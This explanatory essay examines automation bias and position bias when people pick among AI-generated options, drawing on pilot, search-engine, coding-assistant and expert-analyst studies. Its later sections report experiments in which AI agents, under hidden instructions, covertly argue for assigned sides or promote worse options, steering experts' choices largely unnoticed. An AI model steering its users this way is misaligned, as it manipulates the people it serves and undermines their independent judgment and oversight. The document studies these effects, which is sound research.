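# Automation bias when people choose among AI-generated options

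## What does it mean to oversee an AI by choosing among its outputs?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence for it warrants, and too little weight to other evidence. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of pilots, whose onboard computers typically gave them one instruction at a time. Many AI systems now produce several candidate outputs, such as draft replies, possible diagnoses or versions of code, and leave a person to pick one. Picking gives the person something usable, and it also puts a human judgment between the AI and whatever happens next, which is why people describe it as a form of oversight. But it only works as oversight if the person judges the candidates rather than going along with whichever one the AI recommends.

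A programmer using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents (programs that read and change files on their own to carry out a task), might have an automatic test for logging out that passes on some runs and fails on others. With a single command, the programmer can send the problem to three different AI models, each of which works on a separate copy of the code. In the version Cursor released in April 2026, another agent then comments on the three results. The programmer can choose one or ask for several to be merged. According to Cursor's documentation page *Worktrees*, the command does not by itself change the main copy of the code.

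The programmer is formally in charge, but choosing well means reading three sets of changes that may not even use the same file names. One user on Cursor's forum complained that "comparison is difficult for a human reviewer". The agent's comments, by contrast, are readily available on the screen.

### Three ways to present the options

An option list is the set of candidates that a person sees, whether or not their order means anything. The favoured option, if the list has one, is the candidate that the AI ranks first, marks as recommended or argues for.

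In an unordered set, the AI offers several candidates and expresses no preference. OpenAI describes a feature of this kind in Codex, its coding agent: "Best of N" generates several responses to one task, and the user picks the best or combines parts of different ones. The person has no recommendation to accept here, so a careful choice requires some comparison. (A careless one doesn't. Something still has to appear first on the screen.)

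A ranked list orders the candidates by estimated quality, so it shows how the other options compare as well as which one is favoured. For example, a diagnostic aid might list five conditions from most to least probable. A doctor can choose the first condition, choose one lower down, or add one that isn't on the list.

In the third arrangement, the AI recommends one option, often with reasons, and leaves the others unranked. Cursor adopted this arrangement in December 2025 by adding a judging agent that waits for all the parallel agents to finish, picks a winner and explains why in a comment. Cursor advertised this as a replacement for "manually comparing outputs". The programmer can still overrule the judge, but needs to know what the judge looked at. Cursor told one user that the judge examines the logic of each solution and checks it against the existing code, without specifically optimizing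 for code size, style, architecture or cost. A programmer who cares mostly about keeping the code short therefore gets a recommendation based on other criteria.

People can usually edit the output they choose, at least when it is text or code. Whether they can reject every option depends on the tool's design. For example, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can ask users multiple-choice questions during a task, with two to four options that it writes itself. Anthropic warns developers that these options won't always cover what users want, and explains how to add an "Other" choice with a free-text box. Without that choice, users may be limited to the model's ideas. Even when users can easily reject every option, they must then do the task by hand or start again.

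### The cockpit studies

The idea of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's NASA-supported research on automated aids for pilots. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the bias as a mental shortcut in which people use the computer's output instead of gathering and weighing information themselves. The researchers tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the old dials, using flight scenarios designed to allow two kinds of error.

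A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to track a target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had the information they needed to catch its mistakes.

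Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, these students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain their errors very well.

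Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 without it. They were working for course credit, and their joystick task was quite different from flying an airliner, but Skitka reports that a companion study with pilots also found automation bias.

Commission errors carry over easily to option lists. The person picks a favoured option that is wrong, although the evidence on the screen or a quick check would have counted against it. Omission errors are a little harder to apply, because a list of candidates isn't an alarm system. The equivalent of a missed alarm is the AI failing to detect that none of its candidates is any good. For example, all three fixes for the logout test might stop the test from failing without fixing the underlying bug. The programmer should then reject all three, and picking the tidiest one is an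 omission error. This mistake is easy to make because one option can still be the best on the list when every option is bad.

### What automation bias is not

Several other things can push a person toward the AI's favourite, and some of them aren't mistakes.

Position bias is the effect of an option's place in a list on its chance of being chosen, with its content held fixed. It can occur without automation. For example, a friend's list of restaurants could produce it because people get tired of reading. Part of it may be trust in rank, the belief that a higher place signals higher quality. That belief is sensible for a good ranked list but false for an unordered set. Automation bias can occur without a list, as it did when Skitka's students got one instruction at a time. The two biases are hard to tell apart when a tool puts its recommended option at the top, because the place and the recommendation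 both make that option more likely to be chosen. An experimenter can separate them by varying the recommended option's position.

Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information a person receives. In an option list, the first candidate might shape what the reader expects of all the others, even if the reader thinks the order is random. The effect is easiest to measure with numbers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, after a break of two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. One standard measure of such a pull is the weight of advice:

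weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Zero means the expert ignored the advice, and one means the expert adopted it completely.

Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, which they read as anchoring. That reading is debatable, because they also note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational, and their experts did better overall with the AI than without it. Their measure of automation bias is more informative. In about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI. But even a sensible person will lose some correct answers this way if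 the adviser is usually the better judge.

Reliance on an AI's suggestion is justified when the person follows it because the evidence for it, including the AI's track record, is good enough. An observer who sees only the click cannot tell whether the reliance was justified.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI gives people a list of options in each of 100 cases. Each list contains exactly one right option, and the AI recommends one of the options. The recommended option is right in 80 cases, and people choose it in 78 of those. They also choose it in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. In the other six cases, they choose the right option four times.

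| What people chose | Favoured option right | Favoured option wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured option | 78 | 14 | 92 |
| Another option, which was right | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Another option, which was wrong | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the person chooses the favoured option, right or wrong. Here it is 92%. The overreliance rate is the share of cases with a wrong favoured option in which the person chooses it anyway. Here it is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Joint accuracy is the share of all cases in which the person chooses the right option. Here it is 78 plus 4 out of 100, or 82%.

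The AI alone would have scored 80%. Human choices corrected four cases it would have gotten wrong and introduced errors in two it would have gotten right, for a net gain of two percentage points. Skitka's experiment had a similar result, with students scoring 88.67 out of 100 when using an aid that was right on 88.

Now suppose that someone knows only the agreement rate. This is a realistic position to be in, because a tool can easily store logged choices, meaning records of what it showed, in what order, and what the person picked or rejected. Such records give the agreement rate directly, but they don't say which options were right. And 92% agreement is compatible with flawless judgment. If the favoured option were right in 92 cases out of 100, a person who chose it in exactly those 92 and rejected it in the other eight would have the same agreement rate and an overreliance rate of zero.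 (Nor does 92% agreement entitle the AI to claim 92% confidence, since calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often they turn out right, depends on the 80.)

Knowing the AI's accuracy helps a good deal. If people chose the favoured option in 92 of 100 cases and it was right in only 80, they must have accepted at least 12 of the 20 wrong options, so the overreliance rate is at least 60%. But the rate only measures how often people accepted wrong options, and even a high one doesn't establish a bias. A person might get 60 of the 100 cases right alone and be unable to tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. This person does best by always choosing the favoured option, which raises their score from 60 to 80 and their overreliance rate to 100%. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for a related reason. It suggests a cause, and so invites remedies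 such as more training, when several mechanisms can lead people into error with computer support.

### Two ways to test for deference

A researcher can give people cases with established answers, including some where the AI favours a wrong option, and count how often they choose that option. To find out whether the AI's preference caused those choices, the researcher also needs a comparison group that sees the same cases without it. Suppose the AI favours a wrong option in 20 cases. If the comparison group finds the right option in 13 of them, and the people who saw the AI's preference find it in only four, then showing the preference led to nine fewer right answers. If the comparison group also finds only four, the cases were hard even without the preference, and showing it did not reduce accuracy.

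Skitka could compare people with and without the aid on omission errors but not on commission errors, because people without the aid had no instructions from it to follow. With a list of options, a researcher can measure this baseline for commission errors by showing the same wrong option without marking it as recommended and counting how many people still pick it.

The other way is to assign the AI's favoured option at random, which works even when nobody knows the right answer. If a coin flip determines which of two defensible options, A or B, the AI favours, people who choose on content alone will pick A equally often whichever way the coin lands, so they will agree with the AI about 50% of the time. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method with 50 data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom* (2026), and the analysts took the side randomly assigned to their AI agent on 86% of analytical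 decisions.

If a coin toss decides whether the AI favours A or B, people who are not influenced by its preference will agree with it half the time on average. Any departure from 50% is the effect of that preference. People may choose A more often when the AI favours A than when it favours B, and if the two assignments are equally common, the difference is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 92% would mean a difference of 84 percentage points. That would be strong evidence of influence, though the same rate proved nothing in the hundred cases, where the AI's favourite was not picked at random.

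However, people influenced by an AI haven't necessarily chosen badly when both options are defensible, and an AI that gives reasons for its favourite may persuade them honestly. A coin flip alone can't show whether someone weighed the argument for A and found it convincing, or never read it.

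## Do people pick whatever is listed first?

People might favour the top of a list because they stop reading at the first option that seems good enough, or because they trust that whoever made the list put the best option first.

Stopping early can give the first option a big advantage even if nobody trusts the list. Suppose a reader goes down a list of ten options and takes the first one that seems good enough, and each option has a 50% chance of seeming good enough. The reader will pick the first option 50% of the time, the second 25%, the third 12.5%, and the tenth about 0.1%.

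Trust in the ranking can affect even people who read every option. For example, a programmer who sees little difference between two fixes might choose the first, assuming it was ranked higher for a reason. Designers of such tools would want to know whether users are trusting the ranking or not reading the whole list, because telling them that the order is random might correct misplaced trust but won't reduce the time needed to read ten options.

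Changing the order of a list can reveal position bias, but not its cause. To tell whether people stop reading early or trust the ranking, researchers also need to find out what people read, or change what they believe about the order. Some of the classic experiments used search engines, which showed people ranked lists for years before AI models began writing the options.

### Rearranging Google's results

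Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements as they used Google. In their first experiment, 34 Cornell undergraduates answered ten questions, such as where to find New York's tallest mountain. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked much more on the first. That might only be because Google usually listed the better result first.

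The researchers then recruited 22 more students and secretly altered the search results for some of them. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges compared the descriptions of the results for relevance, so the researchers could check whether students were clicking on the more relevant one.

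The table adds together the normal and swapped groups and counts the cases in which a student clicked just one of the top two results. (In a little over half of the 199 cases, students clicked neither.)

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first result | Clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

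When the judges saw no difference in relevance, the first result got 20 clicks and the second got 4. Even when the judges thought the second was better, students more often clicked only the first. Relevance also mattered, since the second result got 9 of 24 clicks when it was better and only 2 of 36 when it was worse. These are small numbers from a few students who each clicked several times, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

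Joachims and colleagues attribute the first result's advantage to trust in Google, because students looked at the top two results about equally. That's plausible, but their data are also consistent with early stopping, in which students click a result without looking at the ones below it. In the first experiment, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time, though the true figure is probably a bit higher because the eye tracker missed some glances.

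Trust may have been a factor in those cases too. Someone who thinks results get worse further down the page has a good reason to stop reading. "The best ones are at the top," one student said in the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007). Eye tracking can show that a person stopped, but not whether they stopped because they trusted the order or had found something good enough.

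*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also concluded that students strongly favoured higher links, even when the descriptions were less relevant. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because its data appear to come from the same 22 students.

The students spent longer looking over the reversed results, an average of 10.9 seconds compared with 6.5 seconds for results in the normal order, the Cornell Daily Sun reported. They also clicked further down, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66. But they didn't fully make up for the bad ordering, and the top link still got the most clicks.

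### Good enough, or the best?

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) found a larger effect when they reversed the order of search results in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* Thirty science students in Dublin answered computing questions, such as "Who invented Java?", using an imitation of Google. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks when it was listed first and 10% when it was listed last. Google's tenth result went from 2% to 41% when it was moved to the top.

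Keane and colleagues lean towards early stopping as the explanation. People looking for a satisfactory answer often find one near the top, but they sometimes go all the way to the bottom of the list if nothing higher up is good enough. This fits the fact that 59% of first clicks on the reversed lists went to something other than the top result.

Earlier work by O'Brien and Keane offers some support for early stopping, the idea that a fairly good result higher up can end the search. They found that people were more likely to click a very relevant result when it came before many irrelevant ones than when fairly relevant results came above it. However, putting results above the best one also moves it down the list, so trust in rank could produce the same pattern. O'Brien and Keane also found a bias towards the top when they showed the results as simple text lists, which suggests that trust in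 Google doesn't fully explain the bias.

List position affected people's choices less in a later experiment. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell experiment with 25 students in Germany in 2016. Moving Google's top result to the bottom cut its share of first clicks from about 80% to about 50%, a much smaller fall than in Dublin. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked.

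Most of these students were studying library science or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task, when they already knew which result had helped them. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but it could make relevance look more influential than it was.

The tasks may also explain part of the difference. Half of the German tasks asked for a particular page, such as a zoo's homepage, and a person looking for one page has little reason to settle for another. But many pages can answer a factual question such as who invented Java. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page, especially when they were looking for information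 rather than a particular site.

### What programmers do with ten suggestions

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) showed 36 people imitation Google pages with such summaries. The top left of the page attracted the most attention, as in older studies, and people engaged significantly more with the AI summary than with the links below it. But the summary was always on top, so its position may have attracted them as much as its content.

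Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that could show up to ten suggestions in a separate pane. They report that participants believed the suggestions were ranked, with the one closest to their intent at the top. This is weak evidence of a general habit, because they cite only one programmer who held the belief and another whose behaviour fitted it.

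Still, the two programmers illustrate the two routes. One trusted the rank, while the other described doing "a deep dive on the first one" and skimmed the rest. If the first suggestion got something wrong, the second programmer looked for a similar one that got that part right. Barke and colleagues call this anchoring, and it can affect the final code even when the programmer rejects the first suggestion.

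Other participants used the list in ways that didn't favour the top suggestion. Several combined pieces from different suggestions. One checked whether the suggestions agreed and took a recurring method as a sign that Copilot was confident, which shows trust in the AI but not in its ranking. Another spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed and wished that Copilot would highlight the differences.

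Programmers tended to open the pane when they weren't sure how to proceed, which is when they had the most use for alternatives but were probably least able to judge them. Programmers who already knew what the code should look like could reject a bad suggestion in seconds, and usually didn't need ten suggestions to choose from.

### A small tilt towards the second answer

Being first isn't always an advantage. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments of AI answers for training other models. Paid annotators saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

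Wang and colleagues combined the judgments of several annotators for each pair of responses. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, their preferences roughly cancelled out. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 of the 5.1 points, with the second response rated slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

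One possible cause is recency, meaning that the response people read last makes a stronger impression. But Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses. If so, annotators were right to prefer those responses, because they were better on average.

The separate helpfulness ratings also favor the second response, which had the higher rating in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first. The second responses may really have been more helpful, but the annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so recency could have affected the ratings as well as the final choice.

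The concentration in close calls is also consistent with both recency and better models. A weak recency effect would change the outcome only in close calls, and a slight difference in quality between two sets of responses would also show up mostly as slight preferences. Showing the same pairs in both orders would distinguish the two explanations. The advantage should follow the same responses to first place if better models are responsible, and stay with second place if recency is.

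Either way, the effect is small. Among pairs with an overall preference, the second response won about 53% of the time. Even if recency explains all of the excess over 50%, the effect is far weaker than the one in the search experiments, and it goes in the opposite direction.

### An exam where the right answer always came first

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reported what looks like a strong preference for the first option. Paid online participants answered questions from several existing tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, they chose option 1 in 38.2% of 513 answers, compared with 20.9% of 1,618 answers on the other multiple-choice tests.

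But option 1 was the right answer to every GPQA question, because the dataset stored the correct answer first and the researchers' website kept that order. So the 38.2% is also the share of questions that people got right, and we can't tell from it how often they knew the answer, found it online, or just liked the first option.

The rate at which people choose option 1 can't show on its own whether they know the answer or favor the first position. With four options, people who guess evenly will choose option 1 in 25% of cases. If they can work out that option 1 is correct on 17.6% of the questions and guess evenly on the rest, they will choose it in 17.6% plus a quarter of 82.4%, or 38.2%, of cases without any position bias. People who know nothing but strongly favor option 1 could produce the same rate.

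Xu and colleagues found that the difference between 38.2% and 20.9% was statistically significant, and they describe it as a bias that didn't dominate people's answers. But the significance test only shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and people may have chosen the right answer because they knew it. The comparison with the other tests is also flawed, because their questions had two to eleven options and random guessing wouldn't lead people to choose option 1 a quarter of the time.

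These were also ordinary exam options rather than an AI's suggestions. In another part of the project, people saw the two answers an AI model ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. Xu and colleagues report that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. This finding is more relevant to AI option lists, but it rests on a close reading of a handful of questions.

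The researchers looked at 20 questions that most people got wrong although one of the AI's two suggestions was correct. In two of the tests, which contributed seven of these questions, they noticed that the correct suggestion was often listed second. To show that people unfairly discount second suggestions, they'd also need to count how often people chose the second suggestion when it was correct. The AI may well have put its preferred answer first and explained it more convincingly, in which case people could have been persuaded by the explanation rather than the order.

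### When place matters most

Being listed first seems to help an option most when the list is long, people believe it is ranked, they trust its source, and reading each option takes effort. The Dublin search experiment had most of these features, and the worst of ten results got 41% of first clicks when it was listed first. The HelpSteer2 annotators were in nearly the opposite situation, with only two texts, no stated ranking, and a requirement to rate both before choosing.

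However, these studies differ in too many ways to show how much each feature contributes. A search user who clicks on a poor result can go back and try another, so a careless first click does little harm. Someone who accepts bad code may not discover the mistake for weeks. The higher stakes might encourage people to read more carefully, but a code change can take much longer to read than a search result's description.

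Copilot's pane of ten suggestions is more like a search page than the annotators' task, so a fairly large advantage for the top suggestion wouldn't be surprising. Favoring the top option isn't necessarily bad. When 14 other students in Dublin ranked search results shown in random order, they largely agreed with Google, so clicking on its top result was usually sensible. But the same habit led people to poor results when the order was reversed, so people who choose this way are a poor check on an AI's ranking when it is wrong.

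An experiment could test whether people favor the first AI-generated option because they trust the ranking or because they stop reading early. Researchers would shuffle each list, then tell half the participants that the AI had ranked it and the other half that the order was random. If both groups picked the top option equally often, trust in the ranking couldn't explain its advantage, and early stopping would be the likely cause. If people who believed the list was ranked picked it more often, the difference would measure how much that belief matters, including its effect on how far down people read.

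## Do experts adopt the option an AI argues for?

An AI can favour an option by ranking it first or by arguing for it in conversation. Herdagdelen and colleagues tested the influence of such arguments in the trial where data analysts sided with their agent on 86% of analytical decisions. The analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, and choosing between methods is part of their job.

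Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary published on 27 October, describes the usual assumption that experts hand the coding to an agent but still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. If that's right, changing the agent's opinion at random shouldn't change the experts' decisions much.

### A farm programme and five coin flips

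Each of the 50 participants played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its member farms and had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants received data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

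Farms chose whether to join. If well-run farms joined more often, an analyst who simply compared them with the rest would mistake the effects of good farming for those of the advice. Analysts can handle this in several ways, and they also have to decide how to define productivity and whose to measure. The table paraphrases the options that Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces from the trial.

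| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results, adjusting for known differences | Compare how results changed over time |
| Farms covered | All member farms | Only the farms that enrolled |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
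| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, comparing changes over time removes any fixed advantage the farms that joined had, but gives the wrong answer if those farms were already improving faster than the others. Adjusting for known differences gives the wrong answer if the data leave out an important one.

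The options can still lead to different answers. Suppose the service raises productivity by 6% on eight small farms that produce 10 tonnes each, and has no effect on two large farms that produce 60 tonnes each. The average gain is 4.8% if every farm counts equally, which meets the board's threshold, but 2.4% if farms are weighted by production, which doesn't.

A separate coin flip for each decision by each participant determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received its side in a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the trial, these instructions told the agent to argue for its side, but also to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

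Cornelißen reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. So participants often saw only one method, with an argument for it, and would have had to think of the alternative themselves or ask about it.

Coin flips decided whether each person's agent argued for or against a method, so comparing the two groups shows how much this mattered.

### What the agent's side changed

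On the four analytical decisions, participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If which option the agent favoured had no effect, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large would be less than 0.1% (p < 0.001).

If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the 86% agreement rate means that the coin flip determined 72% of the choices (twice 86, minus 100). The other 28% would have been the same however the coin landed.

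The sample of fifty people is small, but large enough to distinguish the agreement rate from the 50% expected by chance. They made roughly 200 analytical decisions in total. Even if each person's four decisions carried no more information than a single decision, the agreement rate would probably lie between 76% and 96%.

The agent also changed the minds of analysts who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed (p < 0.001). Cornelißen puts the switching rate at 60% when the agent disagreed, which implies about 7% when it agreed. These rates come from at most about 46 decisions, because the agent stated its view first on 77% of all decisions. Still, the difference is hard to explain if the analysts had no opinions for the agent to change.

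The results for the final recommendation are less clear. Experts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent argued for it (p = 0.069). A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or large.

Herdagdelen and colleagues also examined whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. For example, an analyst might find a gain of 2% and recommend the rollout anyway, although the board wanted at least 3%. This was the closest the trial came to testing whether the agent led people into a plain mistake. The side the agent argued for raised the chance of such a conflict by 23 points, but this result was also uncertain (p = 0.110).

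The agent could also affect the recommendation by influencing the analysis behind it. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the sides that the coin had assigned on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory (they hadn't committed to it in advance), and 50 recommendations aren't many to fit a prediction to. But the result makes sense, because once an analyst has accepted a measure, a method and a weighting, the estimate follows, and the board's threshold leaves little room for argument about what to recommend.

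The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing their results, so registering late gives less protection. This hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is too large to have come from the choice of analysis. It could matter for the borderline results, though researchers who were choosing analyses to get significant results would presumably not have stopped at p = 0.069.

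### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When they had to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When rating the recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen, nobody suspected that the agent had instructions to take a side, and people who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

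These figures don't establish the claim in Cornelißen's headline that professionals follow the agent without noticing, though it may be true. People who have to justify a method usually give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them. The 15% figure does show that a written justification can hide a lot of influence, which is a problem for anyone who reviews an analysis by reading its author's reasons.

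The ownership ratings are also hard to interpret because they concern the final recommendation, where the direct effect of the agent's side was small and uncertain. An analyst who let the agent choose the weighting, got an estimate of 2.4% and compared it with the board's threshold might reasonably feel that the last step was their own. The analyst would be overlooking how much the recommendation depended on the weighting, but might still remember that the agent suggested it. And nearly half of the participants did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

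A more direct test would ask analysts, for each decision, whether they would have chosen differently if the agent had argued for the other side. Based on the coin flips, the true answer seems to be yes for about 72% of decisions. If analysts said yes for only 20%, that would be good evidence that they underestimate the agent's influence.

Other evidence suggests that people aren't very good at spotting a bad adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Most participants still called those advisers helpful.

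### Persuaded, or just going along?

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error, and the trial can't provide an overreliance rate. The coin flips also can't distinguish experts who were persuaded from those who passively accepted the agent's side. Herdagdelen and colleagues say that the agent's side determined most of the analysis "whether they were persuaded or went along".

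Cornelißen reports that on 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even if they went along with the agent on all of those decisions, that would account for less than half of the 86% agreement. In the remaining cases of agreement, participants had at least stated a view or asked a question. However, asking a question doesn't prove that a participant weighed the answer, and a silent participant may have read the argument carefully and thought it was right.

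It would be more reassuring if the analysts had all been persuaded, but not completely. The coin flip determined which case each analyst heard, but it had no effect on how strong the case for weighting farms by production was. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and an expert who supplied the missing case would usually have reached the same decision however the coin landed. Many of these analysts could presumably have done that, since they were experienced in the methods.

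If two methods are equally good, it makes sense to accept the agent's suggestion and save the effort for something else. But two equally defensible methods can lead to opposite recommendations, as in the weighting example, and the cooperative would probably want to know if the future of its advisory service depended on a choice the analyst barely considered. Turner, a data scientist, raises the same concern about analyses in which all the code and calculations are correct. Before signing one, Turner would want to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternative methods.

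An analyst who ignores the agent may just be following a habit or a political opinion. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, was not surprised by the trial, because researchers' discretion over methods has long been known to affect their results. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, discuss an example in which 73 research teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis found that researchers' prior views were associated with their methods and conclusions.

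But teams that all use the same agent may end up sharing one habit, whereas 73 teams have many. When Anthropic's researchers ran the agent without telling it to take sides, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn widespread use of one model could create a false consensus, in which several groups seem to have reached the same conclusion independently but have really accepted the same defaults.

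Alizadeh and colleagues provide some evidence against this worry. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each analyse the immigration data 20 times without human help. Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams and Claude Code exceeded it, producing an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with about 16 for a sample of the human teams. But these agents could run any number of analyses, while the farm task required a single choice on each question, and an agent that tries many methods can still recommend the same one every time.

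The two studies also differ in which step the instructions affected most. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. In the farm trial, the agent's side had a large effect on the methods and a smaller, uncertain direct effect on the conclusion. The human analysts may have been a useful check on the final step, where they only had to compare a number with a threshold. But the farm agent was told to be honest and the immigration agent was told to be selective, which may explain the difference instead.

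### Eleven people without an agent

Eleven people did the farm analysis without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for people who used the agent.

These percentages correspond to about six of the eleven people and three of the 50. A gap of that size is unlikely to be a fluke, even in such a small group. But it may not be the agent's doing. The coin flips in the trial decided which side an agent took, and all 50 people in the trial had an agent. IT之家 gives no sign that chance decided who worked without one. Unless a separate random draw put the eleven in that group, they might have been less skilled or less motivated than the others to begin with, so it's safer to treat the comparison as suggestive. (It is also the part of the trial that makes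 Anthropic's product look best.)

The agent quite plausibly prevented many errors, since current agents write statistical code well. If so, taking it away would protect the analysts' independence, but half of the analyses Greenfields got would be seriously flawed.

We can't tell from the comparison whether the agent improved the judgment calls, because neither option was a flaw. People's choices without an agent would still be useful as a baseline for how popular each option is, but eleven people are too few for a precise estimate. If seven of them chose a method, its true popularity could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

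### Would other experts do the same?

Calling the participants experts needs some qualification, because they knew the statistical methods but were new to farm productivity. Cornelißen also notes that just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with firm views on yield per hectare might have been harder to persuade.

However, IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a sample of 50 can reveal only large differences between subgroups. The trial might well miss a 15-point reduction in the effect due to experience.

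In another study, expertise did seem to help. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science thought aloud while using the same agent on a hiring test from a major US company. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, even though this meant finishing less of the test.

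The two findings are compatible. Iqbal's experts could use their knowledge to find mistakes, but experts who scrutinise a defensible method won't find any. As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors can't catch this kind of influence. To resist it, people need a habit of asking what else they could have done when nothing seems wrong.

The trial also covered just one task, with synthetic data and no real farmers. Lasser calls the task relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the AI's bias doesn't clash with their own. That's a reasonable guess, and if it's right, 72 points overstates how far an agent could shift, say, a doctor's view on abortion. But a lot of professional work consists of decisions that nobody feels strongly about, and Lasser thinks that small pushes on many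 of them could add up to a powerful influence.

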